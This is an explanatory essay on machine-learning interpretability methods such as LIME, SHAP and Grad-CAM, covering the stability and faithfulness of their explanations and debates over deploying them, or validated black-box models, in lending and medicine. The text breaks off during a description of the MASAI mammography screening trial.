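# Can interpretability methods be deployed where reliability is required? Stable explanations, accurate models and the gap between them

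## Explanation methods and what it means to rely on them

An interpretability method explains a machine-learning model's predictions. Banks, hospitals and regulators want such methods because many of the most accurate models are too complex for a person to follow, and people affected by a prediction tend to ask for the reasons behind it.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) opens with the case of Alice, who applies for a loan. The bank's model, which has a good record of predicting who will repay, rates her a high risk, and the bank turns her down. When she asks why, the bank applies an explanation method and tells her that the main factors were her savings, her employment history and the length of the loan. Later someone reruns the method on the same model with the same data. The rating is unchanged, but the main factors are now her checking account, her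 existing credit lines and her credit history. Alice is invented, but the researchers computed both lists for a real record in German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, changing only a setting of the explanation method.

Alice now has six factors to worry about and no way to tell which three to act on. People disagree about whether a bank should use such a method at all, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the methods compute and what users need from them.

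### Readable models, black boxes and accuracy

Alice's bank could have chosen a model that needs no separate explanation. An inherently interpretable model is simple or constrained enough that a person can read how it reaches its output. For example, a small decision tree is a chain of if-then rules, and anyone can trace an applicant's path through it. Logistic regression, another example, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. But a linear model with thousands of weights is too large for anyone to take in.

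A black-box model turns inputs into outputs in a way that is secret or too complex to follow. Deep neural networks are the usual example of complexity. Secrecy is also common. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, cites a British survey in which half of the financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because they relied on other companies' models.

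Lending has mostly stayed with readable models. Logistic regression had become the industry's default by the 1990s, and according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), it remains the default in regulated retail lending. Lenders are tempted to switch because other models can be more accurate. The same paper cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, which pool the outputs of many smaller models, consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC.

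AUC needs explaining because benchmark accuracy, the more obvious measure, is misleading in lending. Benchmark accuracy is how often a model is right on a fixed test set, usually drawn from the same source as its training data. If 5 in 100 borrowers default, a model that predicts everyone will repay is right 95% of the time but useless to the bank. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) treats accuracy alone as inadequate because real loan data is similarly imbalanced and a missed default costs a lender far more than a false alarm.

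The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counted as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1. The model that predicts repayment for everybody gives all borrowers the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. As Google notes in its machine-learning course, the AUC does not depend on where the lender sets the cut-off for refusal.

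Neither number indicates which features a model uses. For a black box, that information has to come from a post hoc explanation, an account of a prediction that a separate method produces after the model has been trained. The three methods below are all feature attribution methods, which score each input feature for its part in the prediction.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME relies on the idea that a model can be very complicated overall and still be almost linear near a single case, and it finds that local linear approximation.

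1. Describe the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email, the patches of a photograph or the entries on a loan form.
2. Make several thousand altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts removed or changed.
3. Run the black-box model on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that near copies count for more.
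5. Fit a linear model that uses only a handful of the parts to these weighted results.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $g$ is a candidate simple model from a family $G$, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the case $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted squared gap between the outputs of $f$ and $g$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. The procedure only ever runs the model and never opens it, so it works on any classifier, including one that a vendor keeps secret. With 5,000 copies it took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016 to explain a prediction from an ensemble of 1,000 trees.

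Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs fit their lines to different data, which is one possible cause of the problem in Alice's case. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge two limits in principle. If the model curves sharply even close to the case being explained, a straight line may not describe it well. The choice of parts also restricts what an explanation can express. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" uses a property of the whole image, which no list of patches can convey.

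### SHAP, with a calculation by hand

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among its players according to what each contributes. In SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) the players are the features. The winnings are the gap between the model's output for this person and a baseline, which is the model's average output when nothing about the person is known. The score of feature $i$ is

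$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S is any group of features that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is therefore the average change in the model's output when $i$ is revealed, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

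Two features are enough to see it work. Suppose a model predicts the chance of default from income and existing debt, and for one applicant gives these (invented) outputs:

| Features known | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.30 |
| Debt only | 0.40 |
| Income and debt | 0.70 |

With two features there are two orderings, and both weights in the formula equal 1/2. Income adds 0.10 if it comes first (0.30 − 0.20) and 0.30 if it comes after debt (0.70 − 0.40). Debt adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after income. So

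$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(0.10)+\tfrac12(0.30)=0.20$$

$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac12(0.20)+\tfrac12(0.40)=0.30$$

The scores sum to 0.50, the difference between the prediction (0.70) and the baseline (0.20). The bank can tell this applicant that debt accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points and income for the other 20.

Lundberg and Lee call this summing property "local accuracy". They proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind that have this property and two others: a missing feature gets a score of zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, that feature's score doesn't fall. This uniqueness is a large part of SHAP's appeal.

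The theorem assumes the numbers in the table are known, but the middle two are hard to get because a model built to take income and debt cannot run with debt left blank. SHAP software fills the blank with values from other people, the "background" sample, and averages the outputs. Hwang and colleagues used a background of 100 people for German Credit, and a different 100 would give somewhat different scores. The number of groups also doubles with every added feature. Their version of German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 groups, so practical tools estimate the scores from a sample of the groups. Kernel SHAP, a popular estimator, is in effect LIME with the altered copies weighted so that the coefficients of the fitted line are Shapley values.

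### Saliency maps

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a feature attribution drawn as a picture of the regions that mattered. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built theirs from the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if one pixel changed very slightly:

$$M_{ij}=\max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|$$

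$S$ is the network's score for the class, and $I_{ijk}$ is the value of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ in colour channel $k$. The map keeps the largest value across the channels. Computing it takes very little compute because it needs only a single backward pass through the network. Unlike SHAP, a gradient measures the effect of a small change in the input, so a feature can have a strong overall effect on a prediction while its gradient at that point is close to zero. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes this problem in a comparison of popular methods.

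Pixel-level maps tend to be speckled and hard to read. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, avoids this by working further inside the network. An image network of the convolutional type turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each register where some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM usually takes the last such stack and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell. It then averages the gradients over each map to get one weight per map, adds up the maps using those weights, and sets negative values to zero:

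$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{k}_{ij}}\qquad\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k A^{k}\Bigr)$$

In these formulas, $y$ is the class score, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ is the number of cells in it, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This replacement leaves only the regions that count in favour of the class.

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the result is a heat map of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to cover the picture. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "cat" covered only the cat, whereas some finer pixel-level methods gave nearly the same picture for both animals. But the map is coarse, so a radiologist who sees part of a lung highlighted cannot tell whether the model responded to a nodule, a rib or a tube.

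### Four qualities of an explanation

An explanation is stable if it changes little when something that should not matter changes, such as a random seed or a trivial detail of the input. Alice's two lists are unstable in this sense. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that stability matters because people assume an explanation of one case also holds for cases they see as similar. But stability alone is easy to achieve. A program that prints "income, debt, employment" for every applicant is perfectly stable, but its output has no connection with the model.

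That program lacks faithfulness, a match between the explanation and what the model computes. A faithful explanation can look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. LIME's explanation highlighted the snow, which was correct about the model, though a zoologist would point to something quite different. Snow here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but has no lasting connection with it.

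An explanation is plausible to the extent that it matches what a human expert would point to. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It will produce sensible-sounding reasons for a model's decision, but those reasons may have nothing to do with how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but doesn't reflect how the model decided may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing reasons, and assumes the model used them.

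Usefulness is how far an explanation improves what its user decides or does. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, although none of the highlights would reflect its reasoning. There is also evidence that faithful explanations can make users' judgments worse. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) had 8,860 adults judge whether an algorithm's credit decisions were correct. People who saw only a description of the available data judged 82% of cases correctly. A fuller explanation, which included the importance of each feature the algorithm used, lowered that figure by 4 percentage points.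 When the explanation also gave the exact rule the algorithm followed, which is as faithful as an explanation can be, the figure was 7 points lower than with the data description alone.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Subhash and colleagues found that what one paper calls "robustness" another calls "stability" or even "fidelity", and *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) adds "continuity", "sensitivity" and "reliability" to the names for stability. "Fidelity" more often means faithfulness, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' "local fidelity", but Jacovi and Goldberg also list "robustness" among the terms related to faithfulness. "Consistency" usually means stability, but Lundberg and Lee use it for the rule about scores that never fall. A claim that a method is "robust" or "consistent" therefore means little unless the reader knows what its developers measured.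 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

### Who relies on explanations

Someone relies on an explanation when they do something because of it that they would not otherwise have done. How much harm a bad explanation does depends on who acts on it.

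A developer uses explanations to find faults before release. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that distinguished online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on its test set. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on web pages from outside the original collection. A developer can look at dozens of explanations, follow up the suspicious ones and lose little time on those that turn out to be noise.

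In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor weighs that list against what she knows and accepts or overrules the prediction. If the list is plausible but unfaithful to the model, it can reassure her about a prediction she should have rejected.

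An applicant who wants to contest a refusal, or to do better next time, needs an even more exact explanation. Subhash and colleagues observe that a list of things to change must contain no false positives, so that if the applicant acts on it, the decision should change. They contrast this with a scientist looking for leads in a model of protein interactions, who can weed out false positives and would rather have them than miss something. Alice could spend a year building up her savings because of a list that would have been different on a second run. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that lay people may be better served by a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, for instance that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan.

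Auditors and regulators mostly care about the model as a whole, such as whether it gives weight to race or age, and about whether the bank has followed the rules. An added difficulty for them is that the firm under inspection often produces the explanations. Hwang and colleagues warn that a system may look compliant under one explanation and problematic under another explanation of the same model, and a firm that can rerun the method can choose which explanation to hand over.

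Experts on these methods hold four different positions on deploying them. The first is that unstable explanations rule out deployment. Galinkin represents this view and concludes that adopting the current methods may be worse than not using them. The second is that a model that has done well in careful testing can be used whether or not anyone can explain its predictions. The third, held by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly, which would remove the need for post hoc explanation. The fourth is that an institution may use a method for a limited purpose once tests have shown that it works for that purpose. This is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's call for a standard of "sufficiently faithful" explanations.

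## The case that unstable explanations rule out deployment

The argument behind Galinkin's position, that current explanation methods should stay out of use, has four steps:

1. A deployed explanation is something people act on.
2. Like cases should receive like reasons.
3. Current methods often give very different reasons for nearly identical cases, while the model's prediction stays the same.
4. So nobody should deploy such a method where people must rely on it.

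The conclusion is about the explanation method, so a bank could accept the conclusion and still keep its credit model. Premise 1 is hard to dispute in lending or medicine, where people ask for reasons so that they can act on them. Premise 2 is a norm and needs a defence. Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and the word "often" in it matters a good deal.

### Why like cases should receive like reasons

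In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) think that an explanation that is valid at a point should stay roughly constant in the area around it, and point out that people may want to use it to predict what the model will do nearby. An applicant who learns that debt raised her risk score will expect a slightly smaller debt to help. If the explanation for someone with slightly less debt barely mentions debt, she had little basis for that expectation.

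The clinical ground is about what a doctor can trust. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, write that an explanation algorithm needs some robustness before anyone can trust it, by which they mean that it should ordinarily generate similar explanations for similar inputs. They warn that a change of a few pixels might produce competing explanations, and that even experts may be unable to justify or understand the difference. A doctor using such a device would naturally question it. (Their own policy conclusion is that regulators should stop insisting on explanations, which is a different position from this one.)

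*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives a more specific case. A model correctly classifies a pathology image as malignant, and the doctor uses the highlighted region to decide where to take a biopsy. The method highlights a different region in a second image that looks the same and gets the same correct classification. The problem is worse here because doctors normally see one scan and one heat map, so they'd rarely get the chance to become suspicious in the way Babic and colleagues describe, and would go ahead with the biopsy.

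The procedural argument is that unstable explanations undermine appeals and oversight. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, calls a decision contestable when the person affected can examine the reasoning, identify a specific point of disagreement and challenge it. Someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model. If the reasons also change between similar cases, applicants have no consistent reasoning to challenge. A supervisor comparing two refusals can't tell whether the bank treated the applicants differently or the method explained the same treatment in different ways.

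*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) illustrates this with a credit model that uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. When a lender retrains the model with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders send refused applicants a notice of the reasons, and with this model the stated reason would depend on the seed.

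### A measure of instability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted something more objective than looking at pairs of explanations. They borrowed the idea of Lipschitz continuity from calculus, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the list of scores that a method gives to case $x$, their local measure is

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

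The measure divides the distance between the explanations for two cases, $x$ and $x'$, by the distance between the cases themselves, and takes the largest ratio over all $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. It is limited to nearby cases because there is no reason to expect similar explanations for very different people.

Take the applicant from the SHAP calculation, whose scores were 0.20 for income and 0.30 for debt. Suppose two other applicants differ from her slightly (in standard deviations of each feature), have the same predicted risk, and receive these invented scores:

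| Difference in income and debt | Scores for income and debt | Distance between cases | Distance between explanations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 and +0.05 | 0.21 and 0.29 | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0.2 |
| +0.02 and +0.02 | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.028 | 0.141 | 5 |

If these were the only neighbours, $\hat L$ would be 5. The second applicant is closer to her than the first is, yet the main reason for the prediction has switched from debt to income.

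The ratio depends on the units, so the same pair would give a different value with income in pounds. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had in mind changes too subtle to affect the prediction much, but the formula has no condition on the model's output. A large $\hat L$ can therefore also come from a neighbour for which the prediction did change.

### The early experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven methods that score input features, including LIME, SHAP and saliency maps. Finding the worst neighbour exactly is impractical, so they ran a search that uses earlier results to choose each new trial. They limited the search to 200 evaluations per case, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower, and set $\epsilon$ to 0.1.

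They began with a toy problem with two features. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. The two methods also often disagreed with each other. They then trained random forests (ensembles of decision trees) on standard tabular datasets and applied LIME and SHAP to them. For one record in a dataset of Boston house prices, the search found a very close neighbour with a considerably different explanation. The features in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, are categories and can't be changed by a small amount, so they instead compared pairs of real defendants from a test set of about 600 people.

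For images, they ran all seven methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. A little random noise barely changed the predicted probabilities, but the explanations varied considerably, and LIME was the most sensitive in the dataset-level tests. Their best-known example uses a larger network, a ResNet, and a photograph of a bull mastiff. The search found a version of the photograph that looks almost the same to a person. The network's probability for "bull mastiff" moved from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map changed markedly.

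This shows that an explanation can change greatly without any real change in the prediction. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the search looked for the worst case and required too much computation to run on more than a few photographs. LIME's results need extra care because dividing the random difference between two runs by a tiny distance can produce a very large ratio.

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by 8 levels, a change that is hard to see. They then compared the 1,000 pixels that each feature attribution method scored highest before and after the shift. The average overlap was below 30% for all three methods they tested. People can also deliberately alter an input to change its explanation without changing the prediction.

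This result seems to support premise 3, because random noise is closer to what a hospital scanner produces than a worst-case change is. The support is weaker than it first looks, though, since the random changes moved small pockets within the maps without substantially altering their overall shape, according to an appendix to the same paper.

### Later findings on the early experiments

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) addressed this discrepancy in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*. They argued that counting shared pixels gives a "false sense of fragility" because it treats a one-pixel shift as a complete miss. They proposed counting a top pixel as preserved if a top pixel in the new map is next to it. On two datasets of small images, using inputs altered to disturb the explanation, this raised the overlap from near 40% to above 90%.

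The second figure probably makes the methods look better than they are. The images in those datasets have only 784 pixels (28 by 28), and the comparison used the top 100. A pixel and its immediate neighbours make a block of nine, so 100 well-spread pixels and their neighbours could cover the entire image. On a larger photograph of a flower, the same change in counting raised the overlap only from 14% to 37%. So the early figures overstated the problem, but by how much depends on how precisely the user needs to know the location, since a radiologist can ignore a shift of one pixel but may not be able to ignore a shift of a centimetre.

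A more basic difficulty is deciding which inputs count as similar. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, and the network misclassified about half of the resulting images. At 0.06 it misclassified 85%, although the images still looked similar. If a network classifies two similar-looking images differently, different explanations may be correct. Kiourti and colleagues therefore propose counting two inputs as similar only if they are close to each other and the model's scores for the predicted class are also close.

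Kiourti and colleagues then compared good networks with deliberately undertrained ones. One of the methods they tested was integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Under an older measure of stability, it ranked last on the good network for one dataset and fourth on the undertrained one. Under the new definition, the methods ranked in the same order on good and undertrained networks. They conclude that older tests partly measured the weaknesses of the network.

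Ghorbani and colleagues had made a similar point about their own results. A saliency map measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input. When two nearly identical photographs get very different maps, both maps can be correct, and it is the network that is fragile. They did not consider explanations meaningless, but asked people to use them with caution.

I think this weakens the argument less than it might seem to. The doctor choosing a biopsy site has the same problem whether the instability comes from the network or the explanation method. The remedy depends on the source, because if the network is unstable, replacing a faithful method with a steadier one would only hide the network's behaviour from her.

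Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, show how hard it is to assign the blame. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and each reached an AUC above 0.99. They then compared heat maps from an earlier stage of training with maps from the final model, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They measured overlap as the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both relatives of Grad-CAM:

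| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

A hospital would pick InceptionV3 as the most stable model if it tested only with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 if it tested only with Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

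Some of the change in the maps may be legitimate. The extra training altered the networks and raised their AUC from about 0.97 to above 0.99, so a faithful map should have changed somewhat. Elangovan and Ting still consider instability unacceptable even when accuracy holds, because it undermines clinicians' trust and signals inconsistent reasoning. They want manufacturers to name their explanation method when they apply for approval and to validate again if they change it, but they don't ask for a ban.

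### Why stability is not enough

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that an explanation that never changes gets the best possible score on tests of this kind, $\hat L=0$ everywhere. The program that prints the same three factors for every applicant would get that score. Stability may therefore be necessary, but it is not sufficient.

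A real method can have a milder version of the same fault. SmoothGrad adds noise to an image many times, computes a saliency map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Kiourti and colleagues found that it was the second most stable method they tested but the least faithful, and they ask whether there is a trade-off between stability and faithfulness.

Yeh and colleagues found no such trade-off with modest smoothing. On handwritten digits, smoothing cut the largest change in a plain gradient explanation from 0.86 to 0.23. It also cut unfaithfulness from 4.12 to 1.84, measured as the squared gap between the change in output that the explanation implies and the actual change. The two teams measured faithfulness differently, so their results may both be right, but a steadier explanation isn't necessarily more or less faithful.

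In a small test, Yeh and colleagues also asked 16 people whether a model was relying on a picture or on its caption. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, 50% with smoothed gradients, and 88% with an explanation built to be as faithful as possible.

In the same paper, Yeh and colleagues show that if an explanation varies much more than the model does around some input, it must be seriously unfaithful somewhere nearby. This improves the evidential ground by setting a limit on variation. An explanation may change about as fast as the model's behaviour does, and anything far beyond that is an error. The result also means that a perfectly steady explanation of an erratic model would be suspicious.

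### The missing purpose and tolerance

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of their measure is ideal for every use. They imagine an image model that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, where the relevant noise varies from image to image. A developer debugging the model wants to see the noise, and so should accept an explanation that changes with it. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the predictions needs to know which parts of the image consistently matter. For that person, they suggest, the explanation may have to be even more stable than the model.

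The measure also doesn't track what people act on. Suppose an applicant's scores are 0.26 for debt and 0.24 for income, and a neighbour who differs by 0.05 on each feature has scores of 0.24 for debt and 0.26 for income. The main reason has changed, but the ratio of the change in scores to the change in features is only 0.4. The ratio can also be high when the main reason stays the same. If a neighbour differs by 0.02 on each feature, and debt falls from 0.45 to 0.35 while income rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the ratio is 5 and debt is still the main reason. A bank that names only the main reason would do better to count how often that reason changes.

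The terms "very different" and "nearly identical" are therefore too vague for premise 3. To be usable, the premise has to specify the purpose of the explanation, which differences between cases shouldn't matter for that purpose, and how often those differences may change the user's action. Alice's two lists have no factor in common, so they would fail any sensible tolerance for advising an applicant, though a developer might accept them.

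A proponent can reply that whoever wants to deploy the method should bear the burden of proof. Few institutions have set a tolerance, and until one has done so and tested the method against it, people should not have to rely on the output. I find this the most defensible form of the argument, but it only supports withholding a method until it passes, which is a weaker conclusion than rejecting explanation methods in general.

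### Whether instability is built in

Rejecting these methods in general would be justified if their instability could not be fixed. Leonelli claims that it is "a structural consequence of approximating a complex function with a simpler surrogate", and that in institutions that need consistent reasoning, an unstable explanation is "worse than no explanation at all" because it gives a false impression of transparency. Leonelli cites 2018 work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola as evidence of instability, but they suggest looking for ways to make methods more robust.

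The claim is too broad. A gradient is not a surrogate model, and the 2018 experiments included a linear classifier for which both LIME and SHAP were stable. There is also a mathematical reason to doubt it. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved limits on how far SHAP, LIME and similar scores can move when the model itself is smooth. For SHAP the reasoning is short:

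1. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs.
2. Averaging over SHAP's background sample can't make the output change any faster, so the same limit applies when only some features are known.
3. A feature's contribution is the difference between two such outputs, so it can change by at most $2L$ times the distance.
4. A Shapley value is an average of these contributions, so it has the same limit:

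$$|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')|\le 2L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

In the invented example with a ratio of 5, each score moved by 0.10 over a distance of 0.028. That requires $L$ to be at least 1.8, so the model's predicted risk could change by 18 percentage points when a feature moves by a tenth of a standard deviation. A lender might reasonably object to that model without examining its explanations.

The guarantee applies only to exact scores, but practical tools estimate them from samples. For a deep network, $L$ may be so large that the bound is useless. The guarantee also doesn't cover random forests, because their predictions jump in steps. Most of the 2018 tests on tabular data used random forests. Still, the guarantee shows that post hoc methods are not inherently unstable.

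Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof of a narrower impossibility result about retraining. It applies when features are so closely correlated that equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. Suppose a lender replaces a model that relies more on income with one that relies more on the debt ratio. If an explanation ranks the two features, the ranking must either change with the model or be wrong about one of the models. The explanation can avoid both problems only by leaving the two features unranked.

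This limit is structural and may be common, since the researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. But it rules out only a complete ranking. The researchers suggest averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie where features are interchangeable. A lender could report that tie in a notice, but the refusal came from one particular model, which may not have given income and debt equal weight.

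## The case that proven performance is enough

Several critics of explanation methods still want hospitals to use black-box models. They consider the methods unreliable and conclude that regulators should stop asking for explanations and instead judge a system by how well it works for the people who use it.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes this case for medicine. It argues that when a doctor is deciding about an individual patient, current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust among staff, make decisions transparent or reduce bias, as people hope they will. It calls instead for rigorous internal validation, which tests a model on held-back cases from the source of its training data, and external validation, which tests it on patients from elsewhere.

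They set a much higher bar than benchmark accuracy. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls their position the "Validation View" and quotes their standard: tests on "as many diverse and distinct populations as possible", with evidence that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups do not fare disproportionately badly. They still see a use for explanations in developing a system. Their objection is to justifying a single output with one. A doctor looking at a heat map, for instance, will probably assume that the model responded to whatever she herself finds important in the highlighted area. (Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanation methods against such criticisms.)

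Babic and colleagues also argue that if regulators approve only models that a simpler function can approximate well, developers will have to avoid the models that are hardest to approximate. This may not reduce accuracy when the data are a few meaningful entries from a patient's record, because complex models often do no better than simple ones on such data. With medical images or genetic sequences, however, it could lead to more wrong diagnoses. Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask for well-designed clinical trials instead, at least for some higher-risk devices. In 2021 this would have made approval harder for many manufacturers, because most AI devices had reached the US market by a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a trial.

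Trials matter because an accurate model may still not help patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard point out in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023) that doctors may misread a model's output or refuse to follow it, and that experts are especially likely to reject a system they find opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore help patients more.

A medical chatbot can do well on tests without benefiting the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues had 1,298 people in Britain work through medical scenarios. The language models did well on medical benchmarks, but the researchers concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgment. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that users often left out information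 or got it wrong, and that the chatbots sometimes misled them. Today's models are stronger than the ones tested, but a licensing exam still can't measure the effect of users leaving out information.

### The comparison with drugs

Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. This is the central point of a 2019 essay by the philosopher Alex John London, which Hatherley and colleagues quote at length. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, but why it works is still uncertain. Few doctors know the details of the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. As Babic and colleagues put it, doctors rely on the regulator's approval and on other experts' scrutiny.

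London also argues that good explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false. A doctor's own judgment is often opaque too, since it draws on years of cases in ways she can't fully explain, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones behind her decision.

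A less accurate model misses more disease, so London argues that anyone who prefers one needs concrete assurance that patients will gain something in return. Without that, he writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley and colleagues reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could be just as lethal if doctors won't use the accurate model properly.

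The comparison does show that not knowing how something works is no reason in itself to ban it. Hatherley and colleagues accept this, but they note that a readable system might still be the better choice where one exists. The comparison also depends on the trials, because doctors accepted aspirin and lithium on evidence of their effects on patients, and a high AUC on stored records is not equivalent evidence. London agrees, and he wants trials against standard care before deployment. He would also restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for named conditions.

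### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best example of such evidence is a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram, and two radiologists normally read each one. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites, between April 2021 and December 2022, either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The software, Transpara, is a commercial product whose code is secret. With AI support, the reading went as follows:

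1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The readers could see the score.
3. They first read the mammogram without any marks. If the score was 8 or more, they then turned on marks that highlighted suspicious spots, each with its own score from 1 to 98.
4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Their instructions were to recall the riskiest 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

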